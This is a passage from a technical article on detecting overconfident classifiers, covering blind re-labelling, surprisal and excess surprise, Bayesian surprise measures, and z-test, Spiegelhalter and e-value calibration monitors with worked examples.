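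Trusting the model over the label can instead hide real errors. In the opening example, deleting all 60 disputed items as label errors gives an error rate of zero and discards all 10 real failures. Doing the same with the white blood cells would remove 624 real mistakes. Guo found 444 ImageNet images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong, although two separate human re-labellings agreed that each showed only its labelled class. Another 36 models were only 44 percent accurate on these images.

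Asking a second model is an unreliable way to find wrong labels. Guo asked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to find wrong labels in ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected because a network had failed on them. A person who labelled 140 of the photographs without seeing any model's answer found 14 wrong labels. The two models jointly flagged only one of the 14.

### Blind re-labelling

When a classifier confidently disagrees with a label, people should re-label the example before anyone counts the prediction as an error, and they should not see the original label or the prediction. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 crowd workers assigned themes to excerpts from community conversations, some of them with a language model's suggestions. The majority's labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40 percent without suggestions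 and by 81 to 87 percent with them. GPT-4's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the assisted labels served as the truth, although its answers were the same. The effect may be weaker for experts or for questions with clear answers, since these were crowd workers doing a subjective task.

Even trained annotators need some protection from being swayed by a model's suggestions. Volkov and colleagues showed their annotators model predictions as optional, anonymous references, but still warn that these may have influenced decisions. The predictions were also unreliable. In an earlier case study by the same group, annotators reviewing difficult images on which GPT-4o had contradicted them accepted or incorporated its answer only about half the time.

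Reviewers should be able to choose any class, several classes, none, or "cannot tell". If they confirm the original label, the disagreement counts as a high-confidence error. If they choose another label, the prediction is scored against that label. If they disagree with each other, their answers become the target. In the opening example, reviewing 60 items instead of 10,000 would bring the count down to about 10 and the SDR to about 1.

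The reviewers should also receive a random sample of items on which the classifier and the label agree, mixed in so that they cannot tell which items are in dispute. This sample provides an estimate of how often the classifier and the label share a mistake, but it has to be large when confidence is very high. If reviewers found no mistakes in 200 of the 9,940 agreements, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate of shared mistakes would still be about 1.5 percent, or about 150 items.

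## What it means for a classifier's output to be surprising

A count of high-confidence errors treats them all alike, whether the classifier gave the true class a probability of 0.05 or 0.00001. Surprisal, also called Shannon surprise, tells such errors apart. For one labelled prediction,

surprisal = −ln p(true class)

where p is the predicted distribution. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. Surprisal is the log loss of a single prediction, so in the animal example the label "cat" has a surprisal of 0.17 nats and the label "dog" 2.17. Each tenfold drop in the probability of the true class adds 2.3 nats.

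Saying that a label surprised a classifier is shorthand for a calculation the evaluator makes. The classifier outputs a probability for each class without receiving the label, and the evaluator then takes the logarithm of the probability assigned to the true class. Most classifiers in use are frozen, meaning that their weights no longer change, so they would give the same output for the same input even after a surprising label.

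### Unlikely is not the same as unexpected

Surprisal alone does not identify confident errors. Suppose an 11-class classifier gives probability 0.99 to a wrong class and 0.001 to each of the other ten, including the correct one, while a 1,000-class classifier gives 0.001 to every class. The surprisal of the correct class is −ln 0.001, or 6.9 nats, in both cases, but only the 11-class classifier has made a confident error.

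The two cases differ in entropy, which measures how widely a distribution is spread:

H(p) = −[p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_K ln p_K]

The entropy of p is the average surprisal of labels drawn from p. It is 0.08 nats for the 11-class classifier, which puts nearly all its probability on one class, and 6.9 nats for the 1,000-class classifier.

Faraji, Preuschoff and Gerstner (2016), in *Balancing New Against Old Information*, use a car park to illustrate the difference between an unlikely event and a surprising one. A driver who parks next to a green BMW with a 5 on its number plate has seen something very unlikely, but is not surprised because they had no expectation about the neighbouring car. The green BMW would be surprising if the same small red car were parked there every other morning.

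Warren Weaver's surprise index, an older statistic, corrects for this. *A surprising result about surprise index* (2024) gives it as the sum of the squared probabilities of all outcomes, divided by the probability of the outcome that occurred. The index is 1 when all outcomes are equally likely, however many there are, so it is 1 for the 1,000-class classifier. For the 11-class classifier, it is about 980.

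### Excess surprise

Subtracting the entropy makes a similar correction in nats:

excess surprise = −ln p(true class) − H(p)

Excess surprise is 6.8 nats for the 11-class classifier and exactly zero for the 1,000-class one. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) treats the entropy as a classifier's estimate of the loss it will incur. On that reading, excess surprise is the actual loss minus the estimate.

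Excess surprise is positive only when the classifier's prediction disagrees with the label. Entropy is a weighted average of the surprisals of all the classes, and the predicted class has the lowest surprisal, so the surprisal of a correct prediction can't exceed the entropy.

When a classifier makes an error at low confidence, its surprisal minus its entropy (the excess) can be negative or positive. For example, if it gives four classes probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the excess is −0.08 nats when the class at 0.3 is true and 1.02 nats when the class at 0.1 is true. For errors at a confidence of 0.9 or more, the excess is always well above zero. The true class then has a probability of at most 0.1, so the surprisal is at least 2.3 nats, while the entropy is at most about 1.0 nat, even with 1,000 classes.

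### Why the mean is zero under calibration

If the whole predicted distribution is calibrated, the mean excess surprise is zero. The proof takes four steps.

1. Take all the inputs that receive the same predicted distribution p = (p₁, …, p_K).
2. Calibration of the whole distribution means that class k is the true class for a share p_k of these inputs. Each of those has surprisal −ln p_k.
3. The average surprisal of the group is therefore p₁(−ln p₁) + … + p_K(−ln p_K), which is H(p). Every input in the group has this same entropy, so the average excess is zero.
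4. The overall mean is an average of these group means, so it is zero too.

The result also holds for any set of predictions that an evaluator selects using only the predicted distributions, such as all those with confidence above 0.9.

The excess surprise of a single prediction can still be far from zero. If a calibrated two-class classifier has confidence 0.95, each right answer has an excess of −0.15 nats and each wrong one an excess of 2.80. On average, the 95 small negative values in every 100 predictions cancel the 5 large positive ones. One large value is therefore no evidence of miscalibration, so statistical tests accumulate surprise over many predictions.

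With more than two classes, the average surprisal can exceed the entropy even when the top class is calibrated. In the earlier example of 100 scans, the confidence of 0.6 in "benign" was right, but malignancy was three times as common as predicted. The average surprisal is 1.12 nats and the entropy is 0.90 nats. The excess of 0.22 nats comes entirely from the two classes that the classifier did not predict. Neither the expected calibration error (ECE) nor the standardized discovery ratio (SDR) would detect this excess.

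With two classes, the confidence fixes the whole distribution, and the mean excess surprise has a simple form. At confidence c and accuracy a(c), it is

(c − a(c)) × ln[c / (1 − c)]

The first factor is the gap between confidence and accuracy. The second is the logarithm of the odds that the confidence implies. Multiplying the first factor by the number of predictions gives the number of excess errors, so total excess surprise is the number of excess errors weighted by the second factor. If the classifier in the worked example has two classes, the totals are as follows.

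| Confidence | Excess errors | Weight of each (nats) | Total excess surprise (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 18 | 2.94 | 53.0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 1.10 | 3.3 |
| 0.55 | −2 | 0.20 | −0.4 |

An excess error at 0.95 confidence weighs almost 15 times as much as one at 0.55, and at 0.999 the weight would be 6.9 nats. This weighting suits an evaluator who cares most about confident errors, but it also makes the total very sensitive to a few wrong labels at extreme confidence.

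### Why a zero mean does not prove calibration

The weight ln[c / (1 − c)] is zero at c = 0.5. A two-class classifier that always answers 0.5 has a surprisal and an entropy of 0.69 nats whatever the labels are, so its excess surprise is zero on every prediction, even if every input belongs to the same class. Gollakota and colleagues call a point such as c = 0.5 a blind spot and show that every loss function of the usual kind has one. Likewise, the excess surprise of the 1,000-class classifier above would be zero even if every photograph showed a cat.

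Positive and negative values can also cancel. Suppose the group at 0.75 in the worked example had made 27 errors instead of 78. Its total excess surprise would be −52.7 nats, compared with 53.0 nats for the group at 0.95. The mean over the 1,000 predictions would then be almost zero, even though one group is overconfident and another is strongly underconfident. The SDR would be 118/150, or 0.79, which indicates underconfidence. The two measures differ because the SDR counts every error equally, while excess surprise gives more weight to errors at high confidence.

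Positive and negative excess surprise can cancel even among predictions with the same confidence. In the earlier case of 600 calibrated predictions at 0.95, the classifier made 3 errors on the 300 sharp photographs and 27 on the 300 blurred ones. With two classes, the mean excess surprise is −0.12 nats on the sharp photographs, +0.12 on the blurred ones and zero overall.

Gollakota and colleagues test for this last weakness by training a second program to predict the classifier's loss on each input and comparing its predictions with the entropy. In the photograph example, a program that could measure blur would predict a higher loss for blurred photographs and do better than the entropy, which is the same for all 600. They prove that, for two-class problems, a program that predicts loss better than the entropy does reveals a group of inputs on which the classifier is miscalibrated, and that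 such a group makes a better loss predictor possible. Because of the blind spot, the result covers only miscalibration at probabilities away from 0.5. In their experiments, the second program's advantage grew with the classifier's calibration error across groups.

Researchers who study language models use the equality of average loss and average entropy as a definition of calibration. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, call a model entropy calibrated if the entropy of the text it generates equals its log loss on human-written text. They measured both in four model families, with up to 72 billion parameters. Before instruction tuning, the entropy was too high, and the gap widened as the generated text grew longer. Larger models were hardly better on stories and encyclopedia articles. Instruction tuning lowered the entropy, and in the largest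 models it became too low, which indicates overconfidence.

The comparison with a classifier is inexact because a classifier's surprisal and entropy refer to the same input, whereas a language model that generates text is conditioned on its own earlier words. Part of the gap that Cao and colleagues measured therefore comes from errors that build up during generation, which do not occur in a classifier that answers once.

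### Surprise as a change of belief

Surprisal and excess surprise use only a predicted distribution. Neuroscientists and psychologists have defined other measures for a learner who revises beliefs about how the world works. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 definitions in one mathematical framework and groups them by what they measure: how badly a prediction failed, whether the environment has changed, how far an outcome contradicts a confident belief, and how much the learner's belief changes.

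In this framework, the learner considers many possible models of the world, each with its own parameters θ. For a neural network, θ would be a setting of all its weights. Model θ gives outcome y the probability P(y | θ). The learner's belief π is a probability distribution over the models, and averaging P(y | θ) over this distribution gives the predicted probability P(y; π). Unless noted, the formulas below assume that the world does not change between observations.

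Bayesian surprise is the distance from the belief before the outcome, π, to the belief after it, π′:

Bayesian surprise = D[π ‖ π′], where π′(θ) = P(y | θ) π(θ) / P(y; π)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln[π(θ) / π′(θ)] weighted by π(θ). An outcome that leaves the belief unchanged has zero Bayesian surprise, however unlikely it was. Faraji and colleagues object that the learner can compute this quantity only after learning from the outcome, whereas the brain responds to a surprising event within 400 milliseconds. They wanted a measure that could control learning rather than result from it.

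Their alternative, confidence-corrected surprise, replaces the learner's updated belief with that of a naive observer who has seen only this one outcome and had no earlier preference among the models:

confidence-corrected surprise = D[π ‖ π_naive], where π_naive(θ) is proportional to P(y | θ)

Faraji and colleagues define commitment as the negative entropy of the belief π, so a belief concentrated on a few models has high commitment. They show that their measure equals surprisal plus Bayesian surprise plus commitment, minus a term that depends only on the outcome. For outcomes with the same surprisal and Bayesian surprise, a more committed learner is therefore more surprised.

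Bayes factor surprise comes from Liakoni, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise*. It compares the current belief with the belief π₀ that the learner started from:

Bayes factor surprise = P(y; π₀) / P(y; π)

A high ratio means that the learner would have predicted the outcome better if it had forgotten everything it had learned. Liakoni and colleagues give the example of a friend who walks to a café every day and suddenly starts arriving early because a new bridge has opened. They prove that, if the world occasionally changes without warning, this ratio determines how far an ideal learner should discard old observations.

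An example from Faraji and colleagues shows how the measures treat committed and uncommitted people. Four candidates compete to become chief executive, and each of four models favours a different candidate. Suppose each model gives its favourite a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. Colleague A, who is committed, puts a weight of 0.75 on the model that favours candidate 1 and 0.25 on the one that favours candidate 2. Colleague C, who is uninformed, puts 0.25 on each model. Both colleagues therefore give candidate 2 a probability of exactly 0.25, and candidate 2 wins.

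| Measure | What it needs | Colleague A | Colleague C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | Predicted probability of the outcome | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Excess surprise | Predicted probabilities of all outcomes | 0.72 | 0 |
| Bayes factor surprise | Probability of the outcome under the current and the starting belief | 1 | 1 |
| Bayesian surprise | Belief over models before and after the outcome | 2.08 | 2.08 |
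| Confidence-corrected surprise | Belief over models before the outcome, and the outcome's probability under each model | 2.90 | 2.08 |

The Bayes factor is a ratio and assumes that both colleagues started from equal weights. The other values are in nats. Only excess surprise and confidence-corrected surprise are higher for colleague A. Excess surprise reflects A's commitment using only the predicted probabilities, because A expected candidate 1 to win, while C didn't expect any particular candidate to win.

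The two measures can differ when two people make the same prediction from different beliefs. Suppose one person is sure that a coin's chance of heads lies between 0.49 and 0.51, while another considers every chance from 0 to 1 equally likely. Both predict heads with probability 0.5, and the coin lands heads. Surprisal is 0.69 nats and excess surprise is zero for both people. The Bayes factor is also the same for both, at 1, if both started from the second person's belief. Bayesian surprise is nearly zero for the first person, whose belief hardly changes, and 0.31 nats for the second. Confidence-corrected surprise is 3.91 nats for the first person and 0.31 nats for the second.

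Tails would give the same values, so the committed person's confidence-corrected surprise is 3.91 either way. A high value can therefore reflect a narrow belief rather than a failed prediction. That may suit a theory of when people should revise their beliefs, but it makes the measure a poor detector of confident errors.

### What a single softmax output allows

An evaluator can compute surprisal and excess surprise from one softmax output and its label. Bayes factor surprise also needs a reference distribution for the starting belief, such as the share of each class in the training data. Suppose a classifier gives a probability of 0.001 to each of two classes, one that makes up 1 percent of the training data and one that makes up 50 percent. Either label has a surprisal of 6.9 nats, but the Bayes factor is 10 for the rare class and 500 for the common one. If the chance that the world had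 just changed was 1 percent before the label was seen, these Bayes factors raise it to 9 and 83 percent. Those figures assume that the classifier's probabilities were right before the change, so an overconfident classifier would produce false alarms.

If the reference distribution is uniform, the Bayes factor is 1/K divided by the probability of the true class. Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that it ranks outcomes in the same order as surprisal in this case, so it adds no information beyond surprisal within a single classifier.

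Bayesian and confidence-corrected surprise need a distribution over parameters, which a single softmax output does not contain. The two people with the coin made the same prediction, so it cannot be used to distinguish them. An ordinary trained network has only one setting of its weights. Treating that setting as a belief puts all the probability on a single θ. No label can change that belief, so Bayesian surprise is zero even for the worst confident error. Confidence-corrected surprise instead grows without limit as a belief over continuous weights narrows to a point.

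One way around this is to train several networks and treat them as the possible models, which researchers also do to measure epistemic uncertainty. If all the networks start with equal weight, the updated belief is the same as the naive observer's, so Bayesian and confidence-corrected surprise are equal.

Even then, the evaluator only calculates the update, and the networks themselves don't change. Surprise can drive learning only in a system that keeps changing its weights. In *Unit-level surprise in neural networks*, Eastwood, Mason and Williams (2022) argue that surprise measured at a network's individual units should help determine which few parameters to update when the data change, and they confirm this in simple settings.

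### Surprise at the input

All the measures so far concern the label, but software testers also use "surprise" for a property of the input. Kim (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, defines the surprise of an input as the difference between a network's behaviour on that input and its behaviour on the training data. Measuring this difference does not require a label for the new input.

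The comparison uses activations, the numbers that the units inside the network output. The tester records the network's activations for the training examples and for the new input. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) describes two ways to compare them. One estimates how densely the training activations cluster around those of the new input, where a low density means high surprise. The other measures the distance between the new activations and the training activations.

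Kim developed the measure to choose test inputs, on the principle that they should be surprising but not too surprising. Retraining on inputs sampled by their surprise improved accuracy by up to 77.5 percent on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause errors. The measure needs no label, so it can also serve as a warning while a classifier is in use. *Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment* (Ahmed, Gao and Rajan, 2024) describes SelfChecker, a tool that uses density estimates of this kind to detect likely misclassifications.

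Surprise at the input can be high when surprise at the label is low, and vice versa. For example, a photograph of an animal from an odd angle may produce activations unlike those from any training image, yet the classifier may still name the animal correctly with high confidence. Surprise at the input is then high, and the surprisal of the correct label is close to zero.

The reverse case is more dangerous. The classifier described earlier, which learned to tell dogs from cats by colour, labels a white dog "cat" with high confidence. If its units respond mainly to colour, the dog's activations will closely resemble those of the white cats in the training data, so the input will look ordinary. The error can be detected only when someone supplies the correct label, "dog", which has a high surprisal.

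## Testing whether errors exceed what confidence predicts

An excess of errors is evidence of overconfidence only if chance is an unlikely explanation. A z test can check this for a fixed set of labelled predictions. Repeating the z test as new labels arrive will eventually produce a false alarm, so that setting needs a test based on betting instead.

### The z test

The null hypothesis is that the classifier is calibrated, so a prediction with confidence c is wrong with probability 1 − c. Count each error as 1 and each right answer as 0. For one prediction, this number has mean 1 − c and variance c(1 − c). If errors are independent of each other, the variances add up, and dividing the excess errors by the standard deviation of the error count gives

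z = (errors observed − errors predicted) / √[c₁(1 − c₁) + … + cₙ(1 − cₙ)]

In a large sample from a calibrated classifier, z approximately follows the standard normal distribution, so it exceeds 1.64 in about 5 percent of such samples and exceeds 3 in about one in 740.

Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 predictions at confidence 0.99 and gets 25 wrong. The expected number of errors is 10, with a standard deviation of √9.9, or 3.15, so z is 15/3.15, or about 4.8. The probability of a z at least this high is about one in a million under the normal distribution, while the exact binomial probability of 25 or more errors is about one in 24,000. The normal approximation is poor here because the expected number of errors is small, but chance is a very unlikely explanation on either calculation.

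Now suppose there are only 100 predictions at 0.99 and 3 are wrong. The standardized discovery ratio (SDR) is 3, higher than the 2.5 of the larger sample, but the evidence of excess errors is much weaker. The z statistic is 2.0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.02 under the normal approximation. The exact calculation is safer at very high confidence, and here it gives a probability of 0.08, so about one in 13 such samples from a calibrated classifier would contain three or more errors.

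Testing low-confidence and high-confidence predictions together can hide an excess of errors at high confidence. In the worked example from the first section, the 600 predictions at 0.95 have 18 excess errors and a z of 3.4. All 1,000 predictions together have 19 excess errors but a z of only 1.8, because the other 400 add a lot of variance and only one excess error.

An evaluator could test each confidence level separately, but each test adds a chance of a false alarm. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) calculates that ten independent tests at the 5 percent level have a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent by the number of tests. The evaluator must also choose the confidence threshold before seeing the labels, because picking the threshold with the highest z amounts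 to running many tests.

### Spiegelhalter's test

The statistician David Spiegelhalter's test from 1986 gives more weight to confident predictions. It starts from the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Let e be 1 for an error and 0 for a right answer. The squared difference is then [e − (1 − c)]², and under calibration its expected value is c(1 − c). Subtracting the expected value leaves

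[e − (1 − c)]² − c(1 − c) = (2c − 1) × [e − (1 − c)]

The term in brackets on the right is the prediction's contribution to the excess errors. Spiegelhalter's statistic is therefore the z statistic with each prediction weighted by 2c − 1:

z_S = sum of (2c − 1)[e − (1 − c)] / √[sum of (2c − 1)² c(1 − c)]

If all predictions have the same confidence above 0.5, the weights cancel and the two statistics are equal. On the full worked example, Spiegelhalter's statistic is 2.9 and the unweighted one is 1.8. *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers* (2026) calls Spiegelhalter's test one of the most widely used formal calibration tests in machine learning and clinical prediction, partly because it needs no bins.

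Spiegelhalter's test weights each excess error by 2c − 1, which never exceeds 1, while the weight in excess surprise grows without limit as confidence approaches 1. Spiegelhalter's test is therefore less sensitive to a few wrong labels at extreme confidence. It was designed for two classes. With more classes, confidence can fall below 0.5, where the weight becomes negative and excess errors lower the statistic. The unweighted test should be used for these predictions instead.

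### Why the rarest errors need the most labels

If the true error rate is k times the predicted rate 1 − c, then z for n predictions is on average about

(k − 1) × √[n(1 − c)/c]

For an error rate twice as high as predicted, an average z of 3 requires n = 9c/(1 − c) labels.

| Confidence | Labels needed | Errors predicted | Errors expected at the doubled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 81 | 8 | 16 |
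| 0.99 | 891 | 9 | 18 |
| 0.999 | 8,991 | 9 | 18 |
| 0.9999 | 89,991 | 9 | 18 |

The predicted number of errors stays at 8 or 9, but each tenfold drop in the predicted error rate requires about ten times as many labels. Detecting the excess reliably would take even more labels, because z would fall short of 3 in about half of such samples.

A sample without errors is also weak evidence that the error rate is no higher than confidence predicts. Suppose a classifier's confidence is 0.999 but 1 percent of its answers are wrong, ten times the predicted rate. A sample of 100 labels would contain no errors 37 percent of the time.

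Wrong labels are a second limit on this test. In the earlier example of 10,000 predictions at 0.999 confidence, they would produce a z of about 16 even if the classifier were calibrated.

Very large samples have the opposite problem, because z becomes high even when the excess is too small to matter. With a million predictions at 0.99 confidence and an error rate of 1.1 percent, z is about 10. Valentin therefore recommends a tolerance, so that the test rejects only if the miscalibration exceeds an amount the engineers chose in advance. He also recommends one-sided tests, which let a system pass if it is too cautious. If a system fails, he widens its predicted distributions until it passes, which for a classifier corresponds to raising the temperature.

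Valentin's recipes are for forecasts of quantities such as temperature or a robot's position. His typical tolerances of 1 to 5 percentage points are too generous for confident classifiers. At a confidence of 0.99, a tolerance of one point allows the error rate to double from 1 to 2 percent. Against a 2 percent rate, the 25 errors in 1,000 predictions give a z of only 1.1. A ratio, such as 1.2 times the predicted rate, is a more sensible tolerance for rare errors.

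### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

A z test's 5 percent false-alarm rate holds when the evaluator runs the test once, on a sample whose size was fixed in advance. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that testing calibration every day at the 5 percent level will almost certainly produce a false alarm within a year. If each test uses only that day's labels, a calibrated classifier will trigger about 18 false alarms a year.

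False alarms still occur when each test uses all the labels collected so far, though they come more slowly because successive values of z are similar. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the z of a calibrated classifier will cross any fixed limit if the stream is long enough.

Testing only on a fixed date keeps the test valid but can hide a real problem. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, give the example of a weather forecaster who plans to check a new model after a year. If she looks after six months and sees a strong bias, an ordinary test is invalid because the data influenced her decision to test early. If she waits, the bias may reverse in the second half of the year and cancel out.

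### Betting against a confidence of 0.99

Arnold and colleagues solve this with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number, calculated from the data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It is like the money a sceptic has after starting with 1 and betting against the hypothesis at fair odds. A large e-value is evidence against the hypothesis because the sceptic would be unlikely to win much if the hypothesis were true.

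Suppose a classifier gives every answer with confidence 0.99, and a sceptic suspects that 3 percent of the answers are wrong. For each label, the sceptic multiplies the current stake by the probability of the result under a 3 percent error rate, divided by its probability under a 1 percent error rate:

- after an error: 0.03 / 0.01 = 3
- after a right answer: 0.97 / 0.99 ≈ 0.98

If the classifier is calibrated, the expected factor is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97/0.99) = 0.03 + 0.97 = 1, so the sceptic neither gains nor loses on average, regardless of earlier outcomes. Statisticians call the running product of such factors a test martingale.

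The sceptic can check the stake after every label and stop at any time. Suppose the sceptic stops as soon as the stake reaches 20. Because every bet is fair, the expected final stake is still at most 1. If the stake had more than a 5 percent chance of reaching 20, that outcome alone would push the expected value above 1, so the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent, however long the stream. This is Ville's inequality.

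With 25 errors in 1,000 predictions, the final stake is

3²⁵ × (0.97/0.99)⁹⁷⁵ ≈ 1,900

This is far above the alarm level of 20. With 3 errors in 100, the stake is only 3.7, too low for the sceptic to raise an alarm. With exactly the predicted 10 errors in 1,000, the stake would fall to about 0.0001.

A test that can be stopped at any time gives weaker evidence than one with a fixed sample size. The reciprocal of an e-value is a conservative p-value, so an e-value of 1,900 gives a p-value of about 0.0005. The exact binomial test gave 0.00004 on the same data, but it is valid only if the sample size is fixed in advance.

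Each factor is a likelihood ratio, like the Bayes factor surprise described earlier. Arnold and colleagues trace the idea of multiplying such ratios to Abraham Wald's sequential tests of the 1940s. Their contribution was to use e-values to test the calibration of forecasts.

### Choosing what to bet on

The bet remains valid even if the sceptic's guess of 3 percent is wrong, but it may then detect overconfidence slowly or not at all. The stake grows fastest when the guess matches the true error rate. The table gives ln 20 divided by the average gain per label in the logarithm of the stake.

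| True error rate | Labels needed to reach a stake of 20 |
|---|---|
| 3% | about 230 |
| 2.5% | about 400 |
| 2% | about 1,500 |
| 1.5% | none: the stake shrinks |

If the classifier is overconfident but its error rate is below about 1.8 percent, the sceptic still loses money in the long run. The sceptic can guard against this by splitting the starting stake between several guesses of the error rate, such as 1.5, 2 and 3 percent. The test remains valid because an average of e-values is also an e-value. Because errors are rarer at higher confidence, a bet on triple the predicted rate needs about 2,300 labels at a confidence of 0.999, ten times as many as at 0.99.

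The sceptic can also learn what to bet on from earlier labels, as long as each bet is fixed before the next label arrives. *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test* (Henzi, Puke and colleagues, 2022) develops such a bet for predicted probabilities of a yes-or-no event. If p is the predicted probability and q is the sceptic's alternative, the factor is q/p when the event happens and (1 − q)/(1 − p) when it does not. If the event is an error and p = 1 − c, this is the bet above. It also works when the confidence changes from one prediction to the next. If the confidence is exactly 1, a single error makes the stake infinite. One error can therefore trigger an alarm just because a computer rounded the softmax output up to 1, unless the evaluator caps the confidence first.

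In the practical version of their test for a fixed dataset, Henzi and colleagues use half of the data to estimate how the event rate depends on the predicted probability, then bet on the other half. They repeat this with several random splits and average the results. In simulations with calibrated predictions, the test gave a false alarm in at most 1 percent of runs, although the permitted rate was 5 percent. It detected miscalibration less often than the classical Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which sorts predictions into bins and compares observed with expected counts.

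However, the classical test's results depend heavily on the bins. Henzi and colleagues applied it to predictions of credit card defaults in Taiwan, using 80 reasonable choices of bins. For a single prediction method, the p-values ranged from 0 to 0.91, so a researcher could have obtained almost any result by choosing the bins.

### Monitors for weather, robots and loans

Arnold and colleagues tested forecasts of temperature, wind gusts and rainfall at 22 German weather stations over about five years. These forecasts are distributions over numbers, so the researchers couldn't simply count errors. They used the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the probability the forecast gave to values at or below the observed one. For example, if a forecast gives a 30 percent chance to temperatures of 12 degrees or less and the temperature turns out to be 12 degrees, the PIT is 0.3. Calibrated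 forecasts produce PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the sceptic bets that the values are not spread evenly.

The one-day wind forecasts at Schwerin were biased in one direction until the end of 2011 and in the other direction afterwards. Their PIT values looked almost even over the whole period, and a single test at the end would have missed both biases. A sceptic monitoring the e-value could have rejected calibration in 2011, when it exceeded 10 million. The e-value later fell close to zero because the sceptic had learned to bet on the first bias and lost money when it reversed, so the fall was not evidence that the forecasts had become calibrated.

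Several monitors from 2026 build on this work. One of Valentin's recipes uses a one-sided e-value monitor to check a robot's estimates of its own position while the robot operates. It raises an alarm only when those estimates are overconfident.

Farran's PITMonitor tests for a change in calibration. It ranks each new PIT value among all the earlier ones and bets that the ranks are uneven. Because the time of a change is unknown, it spreads its stake over all possible starting times. Farran tested it on 10,000 artificial streams of numerical predictions, each with a change after 2,500 predictions. It raised a false alarm before the change in 3.8 percent of the streams and detected the change in all the others.

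| Type of change | PITMonitor: mean delay | ADWIN: mean delay |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden, affecting all inputs | 77 | 27 |
| Gradual, affecting all inputs | 189 | 27 |
| Local, spreading in three steps | 1,919 | 115 |

Delays are measured in predictions. ADWIN, an older detector that monitors changes in an average, was faster and had a false alarm rate of 0.9 percent, but it has no guarantee for streams of unlimited length. Four of the other six detectors, run with their default settings, gave false alarms in about 90 percent or more of streams.

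PITMonitor cannot replace a test for excess errors. A classifier that is overconfident from the start and stays equally overconfident will not trigger an alarm, but one whose calibration improves may. A long stable period also makes a later change harder to detect. Its guarantee requires the PIT values to be independent and identically distributed before the change, and Farran tested only artificial data that met this condition.

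Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, monitors predictions of which mortgage borrowers will repay their loans early. When interest rates fall, many more people refinance, so early repayments exceed the predicted number even if the model still identifies the right borrowers. Xu separates the two by writing

log-odds of repayment = α + β × predicted log-odds

The level α moves all the probabilities up or down. The slope β is 1 if differences in the predictions match differences in the outcomes, and below 1 if the predictions are too extreme.

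To test the slope alone, Xu takes the number of early repayments each month as given and looks only at which loans were repaid early. Suppose exactly one of two loans is repaid early, and their predicted probabilities are 10 and 1 percent. The odds are 1/9 and 1/99, a ratio of 11. With a slope of 1, the probability that the first loan is the one repaid is 11/12, or 92 percent. With a slope of 0.646, it is about 82 percent. A refinancing wave multiplies both odds by the same amount, so their ratio doesn't change. The monitor computes a likelihood ratio for a lower slope from each month's outcomes, multiplies these ratios together, and raises an alarm when the product reaches 20.

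Xu applied the method to US mortgages from the Freddie Mac loan dataset, monitoring them from January 2016 to August 2025. A separate monitor for the level first reached 20 in January 2018, both for a model retrained every year and for one left unchanged since 2015. The slope monitor did not reach 20 for either model, but this does not mean that the slopes were 1, because the alarm was for a slope below 0.646 and the estimated slope was already 0.759 when Xu set up the monitor.

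Another of Xu's rules tests for changes in the slope in either direction. It signalled a fall for the unchanged model in April 2018 and a rise for the retrained one in August 2019. Its guarantee is much weaker, only that the average time before a false alarm is at least 20 months, but it gave false alarms in fewer than 5 percent of simulations of the 116-month period.

Detection can be slow. In simulations with 4,000 loans a month, the slope fell from 1 to 0.55 over a year. A version of the slope monitor that allows for an unknown starting time detected the fall in 99 percent of runs, with a median delay of 45 months. A simpler monitor took 16 months, but it raised an alarm in 81 percent of runs where the level changed a lot but the slope did not.

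### Late and selective labels

If errors are independent and a label's arrival time does not depend on whether the answer was right, the sceptic can process labels in the order they arrive. The bet remains valid, and late labels only delay the alarm.

Forecasts for several days ahead are harder to test, because consecutive forecasts cover overlapping periods and can fail for the same reason. For three-day forecasts, Arnold and colleagues divide the series into three, each containing every third forecast. They run a separate bet on each series and average the stakes. The average of the three highest stakes so far has to reach about 60 instead of 20 to keep the 5 percent guarantee under continuous checking.

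The test gives a false alarm if wrong answers are labelled sooner than right ones. Suppose a calibrated classifier makes 1,000 predictions at 0.99, of which 10 are wrong. On the first day, users report all 10 errors but confirm only 190 of the right answers. The error rate among these 200 labels is 5 percent, and the bet described above reaches a stake of about 1,200.

The same bias can be permanent if some labels never arrive. A bank that uses a classifier to decide on loans never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Like the SDR, the z test and the bet remain valid when predictions are selected by confidence alone, but both can fail if a search has chosen the samples in some other way. The most reliable remedy is to label a random sample of the predictions, chosen before anyone knows which are right.

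### Errors that occur together

The z test treats errors as independent, but they often occur in groups. Suppose the 1,000 predictions at 0.99 cover five nearly identical frames from each of 200 video clips, and the classifier gets either all five frames in a clip right or all five wrong. The 25 errors then come from 5 wrong clips out of 200. A calibrated classifier would get 5 or more clips wrong about 5 percent of the time, whereas it would get 25 or more frames wrong only one time in 24,000 if the frames were independent.

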